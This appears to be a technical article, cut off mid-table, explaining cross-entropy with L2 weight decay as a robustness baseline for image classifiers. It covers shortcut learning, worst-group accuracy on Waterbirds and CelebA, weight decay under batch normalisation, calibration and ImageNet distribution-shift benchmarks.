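# Cross-entropy with L2 weight regularisation as a robustness baseline for image classifiers

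## The training objective and the shifts it is tested on

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cow or camel. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the network predicts the correct labels for a set of example images. The standard method minimises the sum of cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and an L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. Researchers who propose a way to make classifiers robust, meaning accurate on images unlike the training images, usually compare it with this method. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing what the standard method includes and how the test images differ from the training images.

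### The loss and the penalty

For each image the network produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The loss on one image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and the training loss is the mean over images, as *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) sets out for a ten-class problem. With the penalty added, the whole objective for n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ is

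L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; w) + λ‖w‖²

Here w is the vector of all the weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a number the researcher picks before training.

A classifier might give a photograph of a cow scores of 2.0 for cow, 1.0 for camel and 0.1 for horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.66, or about 0.42. If the animal were a horse, the same scores would give a loss of 2.32. If the squared weights sum to 500, the L2 penalty at λ = 0.0001 is 0.05, a small addition to a mean loss of 0.42. At λ = 1 the penalty is 500, and training would have to shrink the weights drastically before the cross-entropy loss had much influence. Both values of λ occur in the literature.

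Under cross-entropy, the gradient that raises the score of an image's correct class has a size of one minus the probability the network already gives that class. This is 0.34 for the cow above but only 0.01 for an image whose correct class already has probability 0.99, so images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence have very little effect on training.

An optimiser lowers the objective in many small steps, each computed from a batch of images. Under plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty is equivalent to shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay. The two differ under the Adam optimiser.

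### What "plain ERM" contains

Robustness papers usually call the baseline ERM, for empirical risk minimisation, which means minimising the average loss over the training set. It is an appealing baseline because it is hard to beat and requires no assumption about how the test images will differ from the training images, and no labels beyond the class labels.

ERM is defined without a penalty, but in practice it nearly always includes one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines ERM as the average loss alone, but its "standard" image runs use an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001, the usual default for ResNet50, a widely used image network. The caption of its main results table describes those runs as having no regularisation (any technique, such as the L2 penalty, that restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely).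 The ERM baseline in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) uses a weight decay of 0.001 on one dataset and 0.0001 on another. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tunes weight decay between 0.0001 and 1, without trying zero.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) still uses this baseline, comparing several robust methods with a ResNet50 trained with cross-entropy and a weight decay of 0.0001. In *OUIDecay*, Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026) count weight decay among the most widely used regularisers for convolutional networks such as ResNet50, and note that most people set one coefficient for all layers and don't change it.

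When a paper reports that a method beats ERM, the baseline is normally ERM with a mild L2 penalty. Isolating the penalty's own contribution requires runs at λ = 0 alongside runs at larger values, and such runs are rare. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) includes them, with seven penalty strengths from 0 to 0.01, and so does *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), whose search grid for small images includes zero.

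### New values and broken links

A nuisance is a property of the image that does not determine the label: the weather, the background, the drawing style, the noise of the camera. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the example of a mammogram, where the label is cancer or benign and the nuisance is the hospital that took the picture. For a label y and a nuisance a they write

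p(y) = Σₐ p(y | a) p(a)

and point out that either factor can change between training and test. If p(a) changes, the nuisance itself has a new distribution. In the extreme case it takes values that never occurred in training, as when a classifier that learned from clear-weather photographs meets fog, or one that learned from photographs meets sketches. If p(y | a) changes, the test images may contain nothing new at all, but the nuisance no longer goes with the label as it did. A duck in a forest is an example, if almost every duck in training was on water. Both the forest and the duck are familiar, and only the pairing is odd.

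Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turn this distinction into two numbers, which they call diversity shift and correlation shift. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, let S be the nuisance values that occur in only one of them, and T the values that occur in both. For a nuisance z with discrete values,

D_div = ½ Σ over z in S of |p(z) − q(z)|

D_cor = ½ Σ over z in T of √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ over y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

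Suppose half the training images have water backgrounds and half have land backgrounds. Waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water, and landbirds make up 95% of the birds on land. If the test set has the same even split of backgrounds but equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each, D_div is 0 and D_cor is 0.45. If every test image instead shows a bird on a city street, D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0.

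A method that helps with one of these shifts may not help with the other. Adding artificial fog to the training images prepares a classifier for fog, but the waterbirds in those images are still on water, so the background predicts the label as well as it did before. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen methods with ERM on four datasets where diversity shift dominates and three where correlation shift does. They scored each method by how often its accuracy fell above or below ERM's error bar. No method beat ERM under both kinds of shift. Three of them (RSC, MMD and SagNet) did better than ERM under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift. Two others did the opposite, including group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of images instead of the average loss. Many of the gaps are a few points of accuracy or less, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

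By contrast, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods and found that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others. The best results came from two generic measures, randomly distorting the training images and pretraining (starting from a network already trained on a large image collection). They also found that a broken link between nuisance and label was the hardest shift, so hard that adding another shift barely lowered accuracy further. Neither study includes the L2 penalty as a separate method, so whether it helps under fog and whether it helps with the duck in the forest remain two separate questions.

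### Shortcuts and core features

When a classifier fails to recognise a duck in a forest, the usual diagnosis is shortcut learning. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder test conditions. A rule that fits the training images but fails on new images from the same source has overfitted. Of the rules that work on both sets of images, some keep working when the images change systematically, and those that fail are shortcuts.

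"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network sorts stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learns location, so it scores very well on new images with the same layout but falls to chance when position no longer predicts the class. Nothing in the training data identified shape as the intended rule. A better-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

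*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) splits the image into a core feature, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and a spurious feature, whose distribution given the label changes. Most people use "shortcut" to mean a spurious feature that predicts the label in training, and the word also covers a rule built on that feature. Which features count as spurious depends on the test distribution one chooses, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut. Shortcuts can't always be found by looking at the images. For example, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces of JPEG compression, which networks can use but people mostly cannot see.

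Cross-entropy does not prevent a network from relying on shortcuts, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a plausible account of how it encourages this. In this account, the network first uses the shortcut to fit the many images on which it works. Once the network gives the correct class of such an image a probability of about 0.99, the image contributes little gradient, so the training signal for learning the core feature weakens. The network can then memorise the few images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

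### Groups, and what an average hides

Researchers measure reliance on a shortcut by looking at the images on which the shortcut fails. They group the images by class and by the value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Sagawa and colleagues made this the standard measure, and recent work such as *SAGE* (2026) still uses it, on the same two image datasets among others.

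Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of a collection of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each class appears on the matching background. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to say whether the hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. This correlation was already present in the photographs, since few of the men in them are blond.

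| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

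Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770. The counts come from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, whose table swaps land and water for Waterbirds. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) labels the two small groups correctly.

The background shortcut in Waterbirds is stronger than the gender shortcut in CelebA. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. In CelebA, gender alone doesn't help, because most women, like most men, are not blond, so the best guess is "not blond" for everyone. But when hair colour is hard to judge, gender can bias the decision against blond men.

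Since the training loss is an average, the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of its weight. Average accuracy has the same blind spot. Here are invented results for 10,000 test images in roughly the Waterbirds proportions:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7,300 | 7,227 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 2,200 | 2,090 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 400 | 320 | 80% |
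| Waterbird on land | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,697 | 97% |

The classifier misclassifies four in ten waterbirds on land and still has an average accuracy of 97%. If it misclassified all of them, the average would drop only to 96.4%. This example is close to a real result from Sagawa and colleagues, whose ERM baseline had 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between water and land backgrounds, which gives it 642 images of waterbirds on land. At 60% accuracy on that group, the standard error is still about two points, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. To report an average that matches the training conditions, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. They could not create more images of blond men for CelebA, so its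 test set keeps the original split.

Waterbirds and CelebA may not represent other benchmarks well. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested whether ERM does worse on some groups in each benchmark, whether the benchmark can be used to distinguish between methods, and whether its results agree with those from benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests, while several others do not, but results on the two agree only mildly about which methods are good. The method that ranked first on Waterbirds also ranked second to last on NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in varied contexts.

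## What the L2 penalty does to a trained classifier

The penalty acts on the weights at every training step, even after the network has fitted all its training images. Its direct effect on a single weight is easy to calculate, but its effect on the classifier is harder to predict because, in many networks, the size of most weights does not affect the output.

### One training step

Gradient descent changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, and the learning rate η sets how large the change is. If C(w) is the mean cross-entropy and the gradient of λ‖w‖² is 2λw, one step gives

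w_new = w − η(∇C(w) + 2λw) = (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇C(w)

Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ and then applies the update from cross-entropy alone. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 the factor is 0.99998, but the shrinkage compounds over many steps. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so 200 passes in batches of 128 take about 78,000 steps. If η stayed at 0.1 throughout, a weight that got no gradient from cross-entropy would end at 21% of its starting value.

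The other weights settle where the gradients of the two terms cancel, at −∂C/∂w = 2λw. With λ = 0.0001, a weight stays at 0.05 only if the cross-entropy gradient there has a magnitude of 0.00001.

Most software takes a weight decay coefficient γ that multiplies w in the gradient. This corresponds to a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² and a shrinkage factor of 1 − ηγ, so a weight decay of γ = 0.0001 is the same as λ = 0.00005. The factor of two matters when comparing formulas from different papers, but rarely in practice.

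### Why Adam needs a separate rule

The Adam optimiser divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. If the penalty is part of the objective, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with larger gradients get less regularisation. At η = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001, the penalty shrinks a weight of 1 by about 0.0000001 per step if its typical gradient is 1, and by about 0.00001, a hundred times as much, if its typical gradient is 0.01.

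Loshchilov and Hutter (*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, 2017) proved that under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches), an L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. They also proved that no L2 coefficient makes the two equivalent under an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the gradient differently for each weight. Their alternative, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the gradient and applies weight decay separately. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photos reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty.

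They also found that under SGD the best penalty depends on the learning rate, because the shrinkage factor contains only the product ηλ. Halving η while keeping λ fixed therefore halves the decay per step. If a robustness paper gives only "weight decay 0.0001" for its baseline, readers can't tell how strong the regularisation was, because that also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training.

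### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum

Training data are separable if some setting of the network's weights gives the correct class the highest score on every image. Once a network has such weights, doubling the final layer's weights and biases doubles every score, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. For the cow photograph with a loss of 0.42, doubling the scores reduces the loss to 0.15, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights can keep growing forever.

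When a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy and no penalty, the length of w grows without bound, while its direction converges to the one with the largest margin. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) starts from this growth under cross-entropy and argues that weight decay changes the course of training by stopping it. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that in three kinds of deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the norm ‖w‖ increased throughout training without weight decay, but not with it.

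Comparing the trained weights with zero weights shows how large they can get. If all weights and biases are zero, the K classes have equal scores, so each gets probability 1/K and the loss on every image is log K. The penalty is zero, so the whole objective is log K. Any weights that do at least as well must satisfy

C(w) + λ‖w‖² ≤ log K

and since C(w) is never negative,

‖w‖² ≤ log K / λ

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses the same comparison with all-zero weights for a general loss. With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.0001, the limit on ‖w‖² is about 69,000. ResNet50 has roughly 25 million weights, so their root-mean-square size is at most about 0.05. This limit holds even if training doesn't find the best weights, as long as the regularised loss is lower than it would be with all-zero weights.

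*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) reports weight norms that show roughly how tight the limit is. The paper trains its networks on adversarial images, which have small changes chosen to cause errors. The limit still applies, because zero weights give a loss of log K on any image. In the paper's notation, the limit on ‖w‖ is √(2 log K / γ).

| Dataset | Classes | γ | Limit on ‖w‖ | Measured ‖w‖ |
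|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.00089 | 72 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0005 | 136 | 51.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.00211 | 71 | 25.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 0.0000005 | 3,035 | 102.1 |

On the first three datasets, the final norm is between a third and a half of the limit. On SVHN, where the best γ was tiny, the limit is about thirty times the measured norm and has no practical effect.

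A bounded norm also keeps the training loss from vanishing. A penalty strong enough to hold the probabilities of easy images at 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives those images ten times the gradient. In principle, this could counteract the fading training signal that causes shortcut learning, according to one account. But ordinary penalties are mild. D'Angelo and colleagues found that a ResNet18 with weight decay still reached zero training error, even when trained for hundreds of passes over a small dataset.

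### Layers where the size of the weights doesn't matter

Most ResNet-type image networks use batch normalisation, which takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If the unit's weights double, the sum, mean and standard deviation all double, so the result does not change. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) points out that an L2 penalty on such a layer therefore cannot make the function simpler. Dividing the layer's weights by a thousand would divide the penalty by a million and leave every prediction the same.

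Weight decay still helps networks with batch normalisation, sometimes a lot. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and no data augmentation. Weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.5% to 86.6% without batch normalisation, and from 86.1% to 90.7% with it. The gain was about four times as large with batch normalisation, even though the penalty could not restrict most of that network's layers.

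The explanation is that smaller weights turn faster. In a normalised layer only the direction of w matters, and the gradient is perpendicular to w, since moving along w changes nothing. The gradient also gets larger as the weights get smaller. If its size is G when ‖w‖ = 1, it is G/‖w‖ in general. A step therefore moves w sideways by ηG/‖w‖, which turns its direction by an angle of about

ηG / ‖w‖²

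The ratio η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate, and halving the norm quadruples it.

Without a penalty, every sideways step makes w a little longer, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the effective learning rate keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues measured a tenfold drop in the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, the squared norm follows a recurrence of the kind that *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) analyses:

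‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηγ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

The first term shrinks the norm and the second increases it. When ηγ is small, they balance at ‖w‖² = G√(η/2γ). Substituting this into the formula for the angle gives a turn of √(2ηγ) per step. This angle doesn't depend on G, so layers with very different gradients all turn at the same speed.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives this steady state for several optimisers. For SGD with momentum α (which averages each step with earlier ones), the turn per step is √(2ηγ/(1 + α)) radians, or about 0.19 degrees at η = 0.1, γ = 0.0001 and α = 0.9. Under AdamW the turn is again the same for all neurons. Under Adam with an L2 penalty it depends on the size of the gradient, so some neurons turn faster than others, and Kosson and colleagues present this imbalance as one reason AdamW works better. Van Laarhoven's formulas for the norm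 and the rate combine to give an effective learning rate that grows as √(ηλ), so the √(η/λ) in his summary table looks like a slip.

The best test of this explanation is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, but after each pass through the training data they rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had at the same point in a run with weight decay. Rescaling these layers doesn't change the network's predictions, so it transfers only the effective learning rate. This closed almost all of the accuracy gap between training without weight decay (73.6%) and with it (77.7%). In a separate comparison, applying weight decay only to the final layer, the one layer without normalisation, made little difference to accuracy. Van Laarhoven reset the weights to norm 1 after every step and found that λ had almost no effect on test error unless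 it was very large.

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". They compared ResNet18 runs that ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalised objective. Test error was still lowest in the runs that had started with a large learning rate. They argue that weight decay keeps the loss from reaching zero, so the gradients of different batches continue to differ. They conjecture that this noise leads SGD to solutions that generalise better, and their measurements support this. The experiments fit their conclusion well for accuracy on ordinary test images, but the conclusion is too strong for confidence, which depends directly on the final layer's weights.

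*From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that, within a single step, the shrinkage factor affects the direction of the weights only by making the step larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηγ). At common settings this increase is one part in 100,000, so nearly all of the effect comes from the gradual change in the norm. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) tracked the ratio of gradient size to weight size in a 100-pass ImageNet run with ResNet50. Weight decay drives this ratio to a common value in all normalised layers. In the simple model above, that value is √(2γ/η), so it rises when a schedule lowers η. Making γ proportional to η removes the rise, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weight and gradient norms with this change.

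The penalty can also shrink weights too much. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that weight decay shrank the normalised layers of a small network much more than its output layer, and linked this shrinkage to sudden spikes in the training loss.

*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) tests the common claim that weight decay stabilises training, using a subset of CIFAR-10. The study measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, which tends to rise during training until it hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay slowed the rise, and in convolutional networks it damped the oscillations that follow. In fully connected networks, enough weight decay made the sharpness level off well below the expected value, at about 80 instead of 100 in one case. But the loss was still irregular, as is typical when sharpness hovers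 near 2/η, so low sharpness does not prove that a run is stable.

### Stability when the training sample changes

In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes the result. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability β as the largest change in loss that removing one example can cause, over all training sets and all test examples. For a linear classifier with an L2 penalty and a convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere, like cross-entropy), they prove

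β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λm)

Here m is the number of training examples, κ is the length of the longest input vector, and σ is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the score.

In the proof, the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. Removing one example changes the gradient by at most σκ/m, so the minimum moves by at most σκ/(2λm). Any score changes by at most κ times that distance, and any loss by at most σ times the change in score, so the loss changes by at most σ²κ²/(2λm). Replacing an example instead of removing it doubles this bound to σ²κ²/(λm).

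For a two-class problem with 50,000 examples, inputs of length at most 1, and cross-entropy, both σ and κ are 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff also show that, with probability 1 − δ, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

2β + (4mβ + M)√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where M is the largest possible loss, which the norm limit keeps finite. With δ = 0.05, the two values of λ at the ends of the range used in robustness papers give:

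| λ | Bound on β | Bound on the gap between test and training loss | Highest probability the classifier can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 110 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0175 | 0.70 |

A guarantee that the gap is at most 110 is uninformative, because guessing 50% for every example gives a loss of only 0.69. At λ = 1 the guarantee is tight, but the classifier can never assign a class a probability above 70%. The guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong enough to affect the fit noticeably. It also applies to the loss and not to the number of errors, since one example can flip a borderline prediction by changing its score only slightly.

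The bound does not carry over to deep networks. Their loss is not a convex function of the weights, so it can have many separate minima, and removing one image may make training end at a different minimum. In normalised layers, the penalty doesn't restrict the function. Bousquet and Elisseeff also note that a stable algorithm has to make a fair number of training errors, whereas deep networks with weight decay can memorise the training set. If a network has memorised a mislabelled image, training without that image can raise the loss on it from nearly zero to a large value.

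The theorem does apply to a linear classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network, but it assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. If 95% of waterbirds are on water in training, a stable algorithm will give almost the same classifier for any sample from that distribution, and that classifier may rely on the water.

### Stability when the image changes

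Robustness to a nuisance shift is about changes to the input. For a linear score s(x) = w·x, a change d in the image changes the score by w·d, and

|s(x + d) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖d‖

A smaller norm means a smaller change in score, but it doesn't by itself make the classifier more robust, because the decision depends only on the sign of the score. Dividing w by ten divides both the change and the original score by ten, so the distance from the image to the decision boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, stays the same.

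As an example, take an image described by two numbers, 1 for shape and −0.5 for brightness, where a positive score means "waterbird":

| Weights (shape, brightness) | ‖w‖ | Score | Distance to boundary | Score if brightness falls to −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The second classifier's weight norm is a tenth of the first's, but it makes the same mistake on the darker image. The third classifies that image correctly with a norm almost as large as the first's, because its weights point in a different direction. A penalty improves robustness to brightness only if it turns the weights away from the direction in which brightness changes the image.

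Changing the strength λ of the L2 penalty can change the direction of the weight vector w that minimises the penalised loss. A very strong penalty keeps w near zero, where the gradient of cross-entropy is almost constant, so w points along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). If brightness is correlated with the label in the training data, that average includes brightness. Whether a stronger penalty reduces the relative weight on a nuisance feature therefore depends on the data.

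In a deep network, the counterpart of w is the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured its squared norm in a part of their study that deals with networks without batch normalisation. Under SGD, weight decay reduced it from 564 to 142 in a VGG16 network and from 2,765 to 1,074 in a ResNet32. Taking square roots, the scores became about half as sensitive in the first case and about 60% as sensitive in the second. Halving all the scores would have the same effect as the first of these reductions without moving any decision, so the figures don't show that the networks became more robust. (D'Angelo and colleagues also discuss a Jacobian, but theirs contains derivatives with respect to the weights and does not measure sensitivity to the image.)

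The L2 penalty affects accuracy on adversarial images. Ghiasi and colleagues trained WideResNets with different values of γ on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. With a small γ, accuracy on adversarial validation images stopped improving and then fell late in training. A large γ prevented this, but the network no longer fitted the training images well. The best value was 0.00089, about nine times the usual default, and gave 45.2% accuracy under a strong attack.

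They then let γ vary during training so that the penalty's gradient kept a constant ratio to the gradient of cross-entropy. Accuracy under attack rose to 50.0%, and the weight norm fell from 35.6 to 7.1. The smaller norm may not be the cause, because WideResNets use batch normalisation, so shrinking the weights in most layers has no direct effect on the decisions. The varying penalty also changes the effective learning rate. Because all these networks were trained on adversarial images, the results show how to tune weight decay in adversarial training but give little evidence of what it adds to ordinary training.

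### Confidence and calibration

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. A calibrated network is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between accuracy and confidence when predictions are grouped into bins by confidence and each bin is weighted by its size. If one bin holds 600 predictions with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other holds 400 with 70% average confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

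Cross-entropy encourages overconfidence for the same reason that it makes weights grow. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) saw this happen on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the cross-entropy on test images rose. They also found that more weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, even well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

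Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, found that calibration improved as the decay rate rose from the usual 0.0001 to 0.001. Above that, further improvements in calibration came with lower accuracy, and from 0.003 upward the shrinkage overwhelmed the gradients and all the weights collapsed to zero. Penalising the size of the scores directly worked better. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, one such penalty cut the ECE from 14.0% to 5.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. Weight decay thus seems to be a rather crude way to control the scores, as expected if most of it acts on layers whose scale doesn't matter.

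*Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that classify the nodes of a graph instead of images. It found that weight decay affects confidence essentially through the final layer, and that changing weight decay in all layers lowers accuracy. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) also reports that object detectors with larger weights tend to be more poorly calibrated.

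*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. The 2017 findings therefore don't describe every later network, and calibration depends on more than weight decay.

Temperature scaling, described by Guo and colleagues, is a simpler remedy for overconfidence. After training, all the scores are divided by a single number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. Dividing the scores for the cow image by 2 lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.66 to 0.50, but "cow" remains the top class. Because temperature scaling never changes a prediction, it can make a network much better calibrated without changing its worst-group accuracy. Better calibration from weight decay is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to use different features.

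## Accuracy on corrupted, restyled and newly collected images

Some nuisance shifts, such as fog or pencil lines, introduce values that never occurred in training. A smaller weight norm limits how much such a shift can change the scores, but the decision can still change, so whether the L2 penalty helps has to be measured. Most studies of accuracy under these shifts use variants of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Many papers use these variants, but very few vary the L2 penalty.

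### Four sets of test images

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation images corrupted by computer in 15 ways, including noise, blur, simulated snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Papers report either average accuracy or mean corruption error (mCE). The mCE is the average, over the 15 corruptions, of the classifier's error divided by that of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better.

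ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, yet classifiers lose around ten points of accuracy on them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the ImageNet classes. Performance on both sets is measured by plain accuracy.

For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 14 shifts in weather and style, such as snow, fog and cartoon style, at five strengths each. They first tuned the generator's text inputs so that its unshifted pictures looked more like ImageNet photographs. Then, for each class and each shift, they trained a small add-on to the generator (a LoRA adapter) whose strength they could increase gradually. The add-on stays off during the first steps of generation, when the layout of the picture forms, so a dog in light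 snow and the same dog in heavy snow have roughly the same pose.

A strong enough shift can destroy the object in a picture, and misclassifying such a picture shouldn't count as an error. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks on each picture, two comparing it with a text description and two comparing it with its unshifted version, and dropped it if two of the four flagged it. On hand-labelled pictures, this filter was right 88% of the time, against 65% for a filter based on text alone. The benchmark reports the drop in accuracy at each shift strength and the failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with the kind of shift and its strength. The comparison covers architectures, network sizes and kinds of pretraining, but not L2 penalty strengths.

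### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a rise on ImageNetV2 may only reflect a rise on ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Their remedy is to take many models trained without any special robustness method, fit a trend β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and measure how far a model f lies above the trend:

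ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on ordinary test images, acc₂ is the accuracy on shifted images, and ρ is the effective robustness. The trend is a straight line once each accuracy a is converted to its logit, log(a/(1 − a)).

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for two ResNets trained only on ImageNet and for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained first on LAION-2B (about two billion captioned web images) and then on ImageNet. A line through the ResNets' results gives a rough prediction of the transformer's accuracy on ImageNetV2. The logits of the ResNets' accuracies are 0.838 and 1.405 on ImageNet and 0.294 and 0.824 on ImageNetV2, so the line has a slope of 0.933. The transformer's ImageNet logit is 1.774, so its predicted ImageNetV2 logit is 0.824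 + 0.933 × 0.369 = 1.168, or an accuracy of 76.3%. The same steps give the other predictions.

| Test set | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ViT, predicted | ViT, actual | ρ |
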